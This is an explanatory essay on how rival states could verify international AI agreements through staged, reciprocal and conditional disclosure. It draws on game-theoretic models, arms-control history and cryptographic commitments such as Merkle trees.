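# Staged and Reciprocal Disclosure for Verifying International AI Agreements

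## What states would disclose about AI, and why neither wants to go first

Under an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), states would limit or report work that each would rather keep private. A government that complies while its rival cheats may fall behind in a technology with large military and economic uses, so each government wants evidence of the other's conduct before it restrains its own. But the information that shows compliance can also help a competitor. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because access that reassures one side exposes the other's weak points. Staged and reciprocal disclosure release information in such a way that neither state has to reveal much before it gets something in return.

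### Two states and one rule

Suppose State A and State B, rivals with comparable AI industries, agree to declare every large training run before it starts and to let each other check. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. Developers measure a run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which an agreement requires a declaration or forbids the run.

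Published proposals disagree widely about where to put the threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would monitor training runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban those above 10^24, although training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times the ban threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals that name thresholds, with bans starting anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Suppose A and B settle on 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, reaches that in about a month if each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

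Daley works through almost the same case with the United States and China, whose experts and officials discussed AI in a dialogue in 2026. The rule gives each state warning but sets no caps. Warning is attractive only if neither state expects a short lead to become a lasting monopoly. A state that expects such a monopoly and thinks it is ahead has no reason to sign.

A declaration is a state's formal statement of what it has or does, which others may then check. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether declarations are true and states are keeping the agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows two terms from computer security, calling the party whose activity is scrutinised the prover and the party that scrutinises it the verifier. Under a mutual agreement each state is both, as *Verification for International AI Governance*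 (Harack, Trager and colleagues) points out. Leakage is whatever the verifier learns beyond the answer to the agreed question.

### What could be disclosed, from less to more sensitive

The lowest step on the ladder is disclosing how many AI chips a state has and where its data centres are. Baker and colleagues rank this as less sensitive than information about how the chips are used, because a list of buildings does not help anyone train a better model. But it could help B choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same danger, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another's data centres over seemingly harmless work. The paper also says that a state might take the risk if it saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage. Harack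 and colleagues add that armed forces which depend on AI chips will not want a rival to know where all of them are, and that the locations would also help someone planning a cyberattack.

How much A gives up at this level depends on what B already knows. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner and to identify the facilities that house 15% of the total. A gives up nothing by telling B what B has already seen by satellite. This is probably why *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments begin by exchanging the locations of major data centres, though it pairs these with updates on internal AI capabilities, which belong to a much higher level of disclosure.

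The next disclosure would be the start date and size of a training run. This would tell B when to expect A's next model and how much of its computing stock A has committed to it. B could then bring its own run forward, or time a cyber operation or a trade restriction to do the most harm. A series of such notices would also show how quickly A can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks lie. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a version that exposes less, in which the developer notifies its own government or an international body before training, and the company that supplies the chips confirms the notice before granting access.

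Usage logs record what the chips did and when. A single entry usually reveals little, but a long sequence can reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and outages show how reliable a country's computing base is. Daley warns that B could combine the logs with power data, satellite images, hiring and scientific publications, and could store them to analyze later with better tools. A therefore has to consider inferences that nobody can draw yet.

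Test results show what a model can do, including in a cyberattack or weapons research, and they also reveal how far ahead its developer is. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that can publish proof of a dangerous capability that a competitor will see. The proof contains no technical instructions, but advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so the competitor revises its estimate of the laboratory's progress and sometimes speeds up. Laboratories with the most valuable leads lose the most when competitors speed up, so they withhold proof more often. Ding's example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI expanded its own restricted cybersecurity programme shortly afterwards, though the public record cannot show that the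 announcement caused the expansion.

Ding's laboratories report danger voluntarily, whereas A and B would have to report it. That makes the problem worse in one respect. A rival discounts a voluntary warning as evidence of progress because it knows that the leaders tend to keep quiet. Mandatory reporting removes that reason for doubt, so a report of danger becomes stronger evidence of progress.

Disclosing training methods and data would show a rival how to build the same AI. If A discloses a more efficient way to train, B gets more out of every chip it owns. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) observes that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI with a notable physical footprint, so A would struggle to notice B's gain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of two countries six months apart, in which the follower draws 81% of its initial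 progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. That figure comes from the model's assumptions, not from measurement, but even a much smaller share would make A protective of its methods.

Model weights, the numbers that a training run produces, are the most sensitive information a state could disclose about its AI. Anyone who copies them can run the model, alter it or search it for weaknesses without having paid to train it.

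The order is approximate. A military data centre may be more sensitive than the size of a commercial training run, and a test result that reveals a new offensive capability may be more sensitive than an old model's training data.

### Order, exchange and condition

Three features of a disclosure scheme are easy to run together, and each can occur alone.

In staged disclosure, a state releases information in agreed steps, usually from less to more sensitive. If state A promised to publish its chip counts in January, its run sizes in April and its usage logs in July, while state B published nothing, A's disclosure would be staged but one-sided.

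In reciprocal disclosure, each side releases an agreed kind of information in return for the other's. For example, A and B might send each other a complete list of their data centres on the same day. This exchange isn't divided into steps and has no safeguard, so if B sends no list, A will already have sent its own.

Under conditional release, one side's information becomes readable only if the other's does too. For example, each state could deposit a sealed file with a neutral inspectorate, in a safe that opens both files or neither. The inspectors would read the files and keep the contents from both governments. This release is conditional even though it has only one step and the states exchange nothing. More commonly, the states would exchange information, and state A could read state B's file only if B could read A's.

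Only conditional release protects a state from disclosing its information and getting none back. Staging limits how much the state can lose at each step. Reciprocity gives it a claim to something in return, but the other side may ignore that claim.

### The cost of moving first

A state that scraps a missile can build another. It cannot make its rival forget a fact, and this gives disclosure its peculiar difficulty.

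Suppose each state values the other's declaration at 3 and puts the harm from revealing its own at 2. If both declare, each gains 1 overall. If A declares and B stays silent, B gains 3 and A loses 2. Once A has declared, B keeps its gain of 3 whatever it does next, and it would lose 2 by declaring in return. If B cares only about this exchange, it stays silent. A can foresee this, so it never declares. B reasons the same way about going first, and both forgo a bargain that would have left each better off.

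If B stays silent, A can withhold only future cooperation, by ending its declarations, shutting out B's inspectors or dropping its own restraint. Harack and colleagues base the case for verification on this kind of repeated dealing, in which rivals can cooperate if each can detect the other's breach and respond soon enough. A's threat deters B only while A's future declarations are worth more to B than what B gains by staying silent. That may well be true for a list of data centres, but it is hard to believe for model weights, because once B had copied them it might need little else from A for some time.

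If A is the leader, B has more to learn from A's methods and test results than A has from B's, so A may give up more than it gets even when both disclose the same categories of information.

### Four tests for a disclosure scheme

The bare rule between A and B does not make release conditional, because the first state's declaration is disclosed whether or not the other state declares. Daley's design includes a jointly governed secretariat that receives the records, and such a body could hold A's notice until B's arrived. Both states would have to trust its staff, although cryptographic tools such as commitments and zero-knowledge proofs might reduce how much the staff need to see. B may also have no run under way. Its matching release would then be a statement that it has nothing to declare, which is the hardest kind to check.

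B's declaration might be false or incomplete. B might declare a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP and carry out one three times as large, use a declared data centre for a run it never mentions, or train in a building that A doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest check, since a cheat will pick the route with the least chance of discovery. For A and B, the weakest check is likely to be the search for hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can pick out most facilities of 10,000 H100s or more, provided that nobody has tried to conceal them. With 1,000 chips, B would need about ten months to cross the threshold, but the rooftop cooling equipment would look like a hospital's or a hotel's. Counting chips helps, because the supply is finite and every chip that A can account for is one fewer for a secret run. Koopmanschap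 and Barten's rough estimate is that about a million chips worldwide may still be unaccounted for.

Test results are also hard to verify. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not confirm that the model a company had tested was the one it was serving to users. If a company declared a genuine score for a different model, outsiders would generally be unable to tell.

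Monitors may learn more than they need to answer the agreed question. To check whether B has declared every run above 10^25 FLOP, A's monitors might ask for chip inventories, wiring plans, network traffic and details of the computation itself, and learn from these which sites serve B's intelligence agencies. Daley proposes letting the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He considers it still conjecture whether anyone can build a system that does this for AI data centres and works against a hostile state.

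Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, say violations should be detected before the violator gains any meaningful advantage. B's secret run on 10,000 chips would last about a month, so a yearly inspection would probably find a finished model that had already been copied elsewhere. The time available for detection may also shrink during an agreement. Gan studies a mutual pause in which the stock of computing power keeps growing, so a state that cheats later catches up faster. In his worked example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader if it cheated at the start of the pause, but 5.74 months if it cheated two years later. Cooperation stops being worth its monitoring costs after month 18.9, and halving those costs moves the date to month 31.8. These inputs are assumptions, so the direction of the result deserves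 more confidence than the dates.

A scheme can do better on one criterion and worse on another. If B fears leaks, it will restrict its data. A will then be less sure that the declarations are complete and will ask for more intrusive access. Engineering also does not settle how much doubt is tolerable. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements.

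Formal models and cryptographic proofs can establish what follows from their assumptions, but not whether governments and machines will satisfy those assumptions. The records of arms-control, tax, audit and export-control bodies show what wary parties have accepted, though mostly for things easier to count than AI. Joint trials and AI prototypes can show that a method works on real equipment, but they seldom show that it would withstand a state determined to cheat.

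## Formal models and laboratory games: when disclosing in steps works

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute the rarity of arms agreements to what inspectors would see besides evidence of compliance. Fear of secret cheating alone cannot explain why these agreements are rare, because a state can always show that it is complying by letting its rival look anywhere.

### How much monitoring an agreement can bear

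In this model, two states divide something they dispute, such as territory, in each of infinitely many periods. State A is the monitor and State B may arm. In each period, A can offer B a share or end the game by starting a war or an arms race. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it can secretly invest in new weapons at a cost k. The investment succeeds with probability λ, and success becomes public at once. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B is open to monitoring.

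Without a deal, B stays closed and arms, and A either puts up with this or responds with force or weapons of its own. Under a deal, A gives B a larger share for as long as it sees no sign of arming. B will not cheat secretly if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − P).

Here S is what the deal saves the two states together, W is what B could obtain once armed, P is what B would get after A punished it, and δ, slightly below 1, discounts future payoffs. The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the largest reward A can threaten to withdraw, multiplied by the chance that B's attempt is detected.

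Suppose S is 1, the temptation is 0.32, an attempt succeeds 2% of the time and δ is 0.99. A must then detect at least 31% of failed attempts in each period. If its satellites and spies detect 40%, the states can have a deal without inspections, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. If they detect only 20%, B has to allow inspections.

Opening up can endanger a state, because a visit that shows whether a base holds banned missiles may also show how to destroy the base. If A learns enough, it will do better by attacking B than by keeping the deal. The deal survives only if what A could gain by attacking an open B, plus what B could gain by shutting A out and arming, is no more than the total they have to share. This puts a ceiling on openness. In the example, a deal needs a detection rate of at least 31%, so any rate from 31% to 45% will support one if the ceiling is 45%, but no rate will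 if the ceiling is 25%. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off, and they find similar results when both states can arm and both monitor.

If monitoring revealed only compliance, B could open as far as A required and lose nothing, so the states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This is a strong argument for tools that reduce leakage. The model also implies that refusing to open is poor evidence of guilt. Coe and Vaynman point out in their appendix that when there is no deal, everyone knows B is arming, and B stays closed anyway to protect itself in a war.

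The assumption that B will make its success public to bargain from its new strength fits AI badly. A state that had secretly trained a powerful model might prefer to use it quietly, for espionage or to speed up its own research. A would then have to rely entirely on its own detection.

### Three historical tests

Coe and Vaynman check the model against Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers.

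Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the security office that guarded him had also concealed the programmes. Washington was trying to have him overthrown, reportedly with help from UN inspection visits, and captured recordings show his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

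Between the wars, the naval powers limited battleships by treaty without inspections, since a battleship takes years to build in a yard that spies and journalists can watch. They failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories for civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so France insisted on inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have found its stocks of war material dangerously low, which would have given France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

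The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded in the SALT I talks, after satellites had made it possible to monitor missile forces. In the negotiations over intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections that both sides considered safe.

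The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, and the archives show officials explicitly weighing detection against exposure. This is good evidence that the trade-off is real and common, but weaker evidence that it decides the outcome. Coe and Vaynman chose the settings for their variety, and they judge the severity of the trade-off largely from what officials thought at the time. Officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can always object to the inspectors. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders also changed their minds about much besides inspection, so it is hard to separate the effect of a milder trade-off from that of better relations.

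### Technology mixed into civilian industry

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) offer another possible explanation for SALT I, which is that Soviet missiles had become easier to distinguish from space launchers. In the early 1960s, the two shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles sat in hardened silos, while the space launchers had grown larger and flew from well-known sites, and American intelligence could easily tell them apart. This change and better satellites may both have helped.

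Vaynman and Volpe compare 24 weapons technologies on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and therefore how much an inspector would see besides the technology itself.

Military nuclear technology is hard to distinguish from civilian, because a plant that enriches reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. But nuclear technology is poorly integrated, so a visit to the plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, and states could accept intrusive inspections. Warships are highly integrated but easy to distinguish from civilian ships, so states could rely on intelligence instead of inspections.

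Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970 were all both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, a combination that Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone. The only agreement in this zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has major verification problems. Talks on anti-satellite weapons show why agreements are rare there. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American space shuttle as one of these weapons, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. American officials struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify that the shuttle was harmless, and the Reagan administration later judged that inspecting space systems would reveal too much.

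Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, and they suggest that states regulate how they use it instead of what they possess. This extrapolates from 24 cases that exclude technologies that merely enable or improve weapons, though they describe AI as an enabling technology. They are also thinking of algorithms inside military systems, which are much harder to recognise than a building with 10,000 chips. An agreement that counts chips or computation, whatever their purpose, does not require inspectors to tell military from civilian work. Inspectors would still see a great deal unrelated to the agreement, because the same data centre may serve banks, hospitals and an intelligence agency.

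### Whether to reveal capabilities at all

Coe and Vaynman treat leaked information as an advantage in war or an arms race. News about AI capabilities can also do harm by changing how carefully a rival works. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is k = x − s. State 1 wins with probability

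e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is zero, each state is equally likely to win, and when m is very large, even the smallest lead decides the winner. The winner deploys the technology, which is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hits both states. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely, where η measures enmity.

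The result is clearest when even the smallest lead wins the race and each state knows the other's capability. The leader then sets its safety at the gap in capability divided by η, up to the maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.9 can be completely safe. If it is ahead by 0.45, it accepts a 50% risk of disaster if it wins, and if it is ahead by 0.09, a 90% risk. Revealing capabilities therefore leads rivals to take more care if they prove to be far apart, and to cut safety if they prove to be close.

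The value of m determines which effect is larger on average across all possible gaps. In an example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, open capabilities are safer than secret ones when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that. When m is low, cutting corners only slightly improves even a close rival's chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to rise as a technology matures and researchers learn what remains to be done.

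The paper illustrates the model with the missile race of the 1950s. The United States built long-range missiles quickly because it believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Credible disclosure might have slowed that race. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 sped it up, because it showed the United States that its rival was slightly ahead and revived an American programme beset by delays. These cases show that both effects are plausible, but not how often each occurs.

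The model takes what each state knows as given, so it does not explain when a state would choose to disclose. It also implies that A and B cannot tell in advance whether revealing their capabilities is safe, because that depends on the gap between them, which neither knows until both have disclosed. A neutral body could compare the two in private and announce the result only if the gap was large, but then both states could infer from its silence that they were close. Disclosing only whether an AI model has crossed one agreed danger threshold is probably safer than exchanging full test scores, although Ding's work suggests that even a yes would reveal something about progress.

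### Disclosure that depends on the other side's commitments

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) analyzes what rivals could achieve if each could tie its disclosure to the other's commitments. In the main example, Country 1 offers Country 2 a share of a disputed territory. Country 2 knows its army is strong, but Country 1 thinks the army is probably weak and makes a low offer, so Country 2 refuses and they fight. Inspectors could prevent the war by confirming the army's strength, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point.

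Suppose Country 1 can launch a surprise attack on one of two places, each equally likely to be the right one. It gains 4 points if it strikes the right place and loses 6 if it strikes the wrong one. A guess loses 1 point on average, so Country 1 doesn't launch a surprise attack. But an inspectors' report would show it where to strike, and the attack would then gain 4 points. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war goes ahead even though Country 2 could have proved its strength by letting them in.

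Now suppose each country delegates its decisions to a device that can examine the other's device before acting. Country 2's device reveals everything if Country 1's device is bound to offer the agreed share and leave the weak point alone. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes Country 1. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure while the others were punishing it. These include the efficient ones, where no player can do better without making another worse off. They stress that unconditional disclosure cannot always achieve this.

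The proof assumes that nobody can disclose anything false, which inspectors and measuring equipment can partly ensure between states. It also assumes that each side can read the other's commitments and that the commitments bind. States meet neither of the last two conditions, because a government cannot lay its decision-making open to a rival, and nothing reliably stops it from using what it has learned once its interests change. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time had these abilities. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly warns that it may be impractical to make parties reveal their strategies or source code.

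The missing commitment matters even if the exchange works perfectly, because conditional release cannot control what a state does after reading the other's file. With no other safeguard, Country 1 could hand over its own secrets, learn the weak point and attack.

Computer programs could come closer to the ideal. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a program that discloses and cooperates if the other programs do. With a small probability it cooperates regardless, which keeps the programs from checking one another forever. If that probability is 1%, a cheat can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. DiGiovanni and Clifton also imagine a sealed environment in which copies of two AI agents examine each other. The environment deletes its contents if one copy tries to send out something the other side has withheld.

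### One large swap against ten small ones

States with no way to bind themselves to an agreement can still disclose information in parts. Suppose A and B each hold information that would benefit the other by 30 units and harm its owner by 20 if revealed. They agree to swap, but either can hold back at the last moment, because cryptographers have shown that two parties cannot guarantee a fair exchange without outside help. If they swap everything at once, a state that withholds avoids a loss of 20, and a state that discloses while the other withholds loses 20. If they divide the information into ten equal parts and stop at the first default, each of these amounts falls to 2.

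At every step, a state can weigh the 2 it would save by withholding against a net gain of 1 from each later step. The nine steps after the first are worth 9, and the two after the eighth are worth 2, which is just enough to offset the saving. No steps follow the tenth, so both states withhold there. Disclosing at the ninth step therefore can't secure disclosure at the tenth, so both withhold at the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. If both states know the number of steps and care only about these payoffs, ten small swaps fail just as one large swap does, although dividing the information limits what a state can lose by trusting the other.

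A benefit that continues after the last step can supply that reason. Let V be the value to each state of something the other would end after a default, such as inspection rights or restraint in training. A state then continues as long as

cost of the next release ≤ net gains from later steps + V.

The tenth step holds only if V is at least 2, which is also enough for every earlier step. The single swap would need a V of 20. The same continuing relationship can therefore protect ten times as much information if the states release it in ten parts.

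The parties can also avoid having a last step. Suppose they exchange notices every quarter, each a gain of 3 to the recipient and a loss of 2 to the sender, and both expect another round with probability p. Then neither gains by withholding if p is at least 2/3. With a fixed stock of information, they can make each release smaller than the one before. If neither minds waiting and each release is no more than a third of what remains, the gains still to come are always at least as large as the loss a party would avoid by withholding. If each release is exactly a third, less than 2% of the stock is left after ten releases. The economists Rohan Pitchford and Christopher Snyder found a similar pattern in 2004, in a model of a seller who makes ever smaller investments for a buyer and stops if the buyer fails to pay.

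Real secrets may not divide so evenly. A list of data centres can be disclosed a few entries at a time. But the first nine pages of a training method might be useless without the tenth, or the first three might let a skilled rival guess the rest, so most of the harm from disclosure would come from a single step.

Releasing the least sensitive information first causes the same problem, because the largest temptation comes at the end, when the fewest gains remain. If a side loses 1 from each of the first nine releases and 11 from the tenth, V has to be at least 11. A and B might therefore complete the early stages of a disclosure scheme easily and still fail at test results or training methods. Success with chip counts would be weak evidence that they could complete the later stages.

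### Starting small, and Osgood's proposal

The two states still have good reason to begin with small releases, because neither knows what the other intends. In two papers on starting small (1999 and 2002), the economist Joel Watson studied partners who may each be reliable or may be waiting to cheat. He showed that reliable partners can build up to full cooperation even from very low trust, if the stakes start low enough and rise over time.

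Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to keep its word throughout or default at once. In a single swap, A gains 10 if B keeps its word and loses 20 if B defaults, so the expected value is −5 and A refuses. With ten equal steps, an immediate default loses A only 2, and the expected value rises to 4. Small first steps expose impatient cheats, but a patient cheat would behave well until a release was valuable enough to steal. Only the continuing benefit of the exchange deters that kind of cheat.

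One side still has to move first, and in 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for doing so called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out as promised and invites the rival to reciprocate, but does not make the step conditional on that. It keeps taking small steps for a while, takes larger ones if the rival responds and answers any aggression with measured retaliation. It always keeps enough strength that no single step endangers it.

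Psychologists tested such strategies mainly with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The usual version offers only full cooperation or full defection, as Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues observed in *War Hawks and Peace Doves* (1965), so players cannot take a small step. In a later experiment, 120 people played a game with six choices against a simulated opponent that used either GRIT alone or GRIT combined with tit-for-tat (copying the other player's last move). The experiment also varied the amount of communication. Adding tit-for-tat to GRIT brought no advantage.

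Another experiment examined how retaliation affects later promises. When a subject penalised the simulated opponent, the opponent responded with an equal penalty, with a penalty of 5 or 20 points, or not at all. The opponent then made a series of honest promises to cooperate. Subjects who had met equal retaliation cooperated more at first, but the effect faded, presumably because the opponent never retaliated when they exploited its promises. An opponent that had not retaliated at all did not do significantly worse. How experimenters present such games also affects how people play them, as Keiffer and Deutsch noted in a Columbia University report from the 1960s.

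These results transfer poorly to governments with AI secrets. The subjects played for points against a program, and a player who felt cheated could stop cooperating in the next round, having lost little. A state that has revealed a training method cannot make it secret again. The games also left out false declarations, among the main worries in verification. A cautious rule for A and B would be to take the first step unconditionally only if it gives away little, and to make later steps depend on the response. Listing data centres that satellites have already found would be one such first step.

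### Leaders and laggards

So far A and B have had equally valuable secrets. Suppose instead that A leads, so that its disclosure is worth 5 to B and costs A 4, while B's disclosure is worth 2 to A and costs B 1. If they swap the same categories of information, A loses 2 and B gains 4. To win A's consent, B would have to add something worth at least 2 to A that costs B less than 4.

The side receiving disclosures might offer restraint in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a bargain and is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not diverting material to weapons. In the model, a leader and a laggard do research in each period. Discoveries arrive by chance and bring immediate benefits, and at some unknown point one of them will be a decisive breakthrough. Research can also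 cause accidents that hurt both sides. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side defaults, both go back to racing.

Money could not replace shared knowledge here. The laggard can take a single payment and race anyway. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once the laggard is too far behind to catch up, and the laggard, foreseeing this, will refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard strong enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to share. The leader does keep its final discovery to itself, but neither side knows beforehand which discovery will be final.

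The bargain works only if both sides prefer it, which depends on the gap between them. In one example, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race. When the gap is two discoveries, both sides prefer the bargain, and when it is three or more, the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to share. This pattern appears when the decisive breakthrough is very valuable and ordinary advances are fairly valuable too. When ordinary advances are worth less, a wide gap helps because a laggard with no hope of winning will accept a bargain or drop out. The thresholds of two and three depend on the chosen inputs, and there is no agreed measure of one discovery outside the model.

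The model suggests that A and B trade different kinds of things. A might release older methods, or techniques for making AI safer, in return for access to B's sites and limits on its training runs. These releases would strengthen B as well as inform it. The bargain also depends on keeping B close to A in capability, and in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, rivals are most tempted to cut safety when they are close and know it. If the agreement broke down, A and B could end up in a more dangerous race than they would have run without it.

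## Cryptographic protocols for committing now and revealing later

Cryptography can bind a country to the exact contents of a document that nobody else has read. State A could commit to its list of training runs today, show State B one entry at a time over several years, and prove with each entry that it has not altered the list. Unlike DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices, cryptography cannot bind a country to its future conduct.

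### Hash functions and commitments

A cryptographic hash function is a public procedure that turns a message of any length into a short code, called a hash, which is usually 256 or 512 bits (0s and 1s) long. The same message always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives a completely different one. Anyone can calculate a message's hash quickly, but it should be infeasible to work out the message from its hash or to find two different messages with the same hash (a collision).

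With a sound 256-bit hash function, an attacker has to try about 2^256 messages to find one that produces a given hash. Finding a collision takes only about 2^128 attempts, because any two messages with the same hash will do. At 10^18 messages a second, finding a collision would still take about ten trillion years.

To make a commitment, A hashes its declaration and gives B only the hash. When A later shows the declaration, B hashes it and compares the two hashes. The commitment is hiding if B can learn nothing about the declaration from the hash, and binding if A cannot produce a different declaration with the same hash. But if the declaration stated only how many training runs A had under way, B could hash "0 runs", "1 run", "2 runs" and so on until one matched. A therefore adds a long random number to the declaration before hashing, and reveals that number only when it shows the declaration.

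### A tree of four training runs

If A commits to the whole declaration with a single hash, it can later show everything or nothing. A Merkle tree lets A show entries one at a time. A hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing and hashing until one hash, the root, remains. The root commits A to every entry.

Suppose A has four training runs to declare. The contents and codes in the table are invented, and a real 256-bit hash would have 64 characters instead of four.

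| Item | What A hashes | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP, site P, January, random number | 7c1e |
| Run 2 | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, site Q, March, random number | b904 |
| Run 3 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP, site P, June, random number | 2fa7 |
| Run 4 | 5 × 10^25 FLOP, site R, September, random number | e05d |
| Runs 1 and 2 | 7c1e and b904 | 91d3 |
| Runs 3 and 4 | 2fa7 and e05d | 4ab8 |
| Root | 91d3 and 4ab8 | c62f |

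At first, A gives B only the hash c62f. To reveal Run 3, A sends the entry, its random number, and two other hashes, e05d and 91d3. B hashes the entry with its random number to get 2fa7, hashes that together with e05d to get 4ab8, and hashes that together with 91d3 to get c62f. The match shows that the declaration contained this exact entry from the start. If A had since lowered the run's size in the entry to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, B's first hash would be different and the final hash would not match c62f.

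B learns that the tree has room for four entries, but nothing about the size or place of the other three runs. A could disguise the number of runs by adding empty entries. The proof stays short as the list grows. For a million entries, A would send 20 hashes.

### An escrow for treaty declarations

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes a disarmament scheme built on such a tree. Its example is North Korea, which might fear that the United States would use a full list of its nuclear sites to choose targets if talks collapsed. Under the scheme, North Korea would write out the complete list at the start, perhaps even before negotiations began, and hand over only the root.

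The tree has a leaf, or bottom entry, for every place on the map. Philippe and colleagues lay a grid over the country from 37.5° to 43.5° north and from 124° to 131° east. The grid lines are one minute of arc apart, the precision that existing arms treaties require for coordinates, so each square measures about 1.15 by 0.89 miles. This gives 7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 grid points. Joining a point's two coordinates in binary gives an 18-bit key. For example, the point (420, 360) has the key 110100100101101000. Each bit of the key gives the direction to take at one fork between the root of the tree and the point's leaf.

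Each leaf contains a commitment, either to the details of a site or to the statement that nothing is there. North Korea would probably have only 100 to 200 sites to declare, so nearly all the leaves would be empty. Empty leaves would look the same as the others to the United States, so it could not tell how many sites the list contained or where they were. To open one leaf, North Korea would send the leaf's contents and 18 other hashes, together less than a page of text.

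The outer message in a site's entry contains a random number from North Korea and another from the inspectors. The second number proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving it. The message also gives the type of facility, its coordinates and its status, and it ends with the hash of an inner message. The inner message lists the warheads and missiles at the site and the amounts and composition of its uranium and plutonium. North Korea could therefore admit one year that a place is a weapons store, and reveal what is inside only shortly before an inspection. The inner message needs its own random number, because otherwise the inspectors could guess warhead counts until one matched the hash.

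### Inspections and challenges

Philippe and colleagues describe a freeze in which North Korea stops producing weapons material and promises not to move items between sites, while satellites watch for movement. American inspectors visit the sites North Korea has opened, compare the contents with the declaration and tag what they find. Each match makes the rest of the declaration more believable.

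How much checking a few sites adds to the credibility of the whole declaration depends on who picks them. North Korea would rather begin with sites that Washington already knows about, but an honest entry for one of those is weak evidence that the others are honest. Random selection is much more informative. If 10 of 150 entries were false, 20 random visits would have a 77% chance of reaching at least one of them. In *Verification Without a Treaty* (2025), Patton and Podvig suggest a way to keep either side from steering the choice. A state that wants to show that some of its missile silos are empty makes a cryptographically protected declaration, a public source of random numbers determines which silo to check, and satellites provide the evidence.

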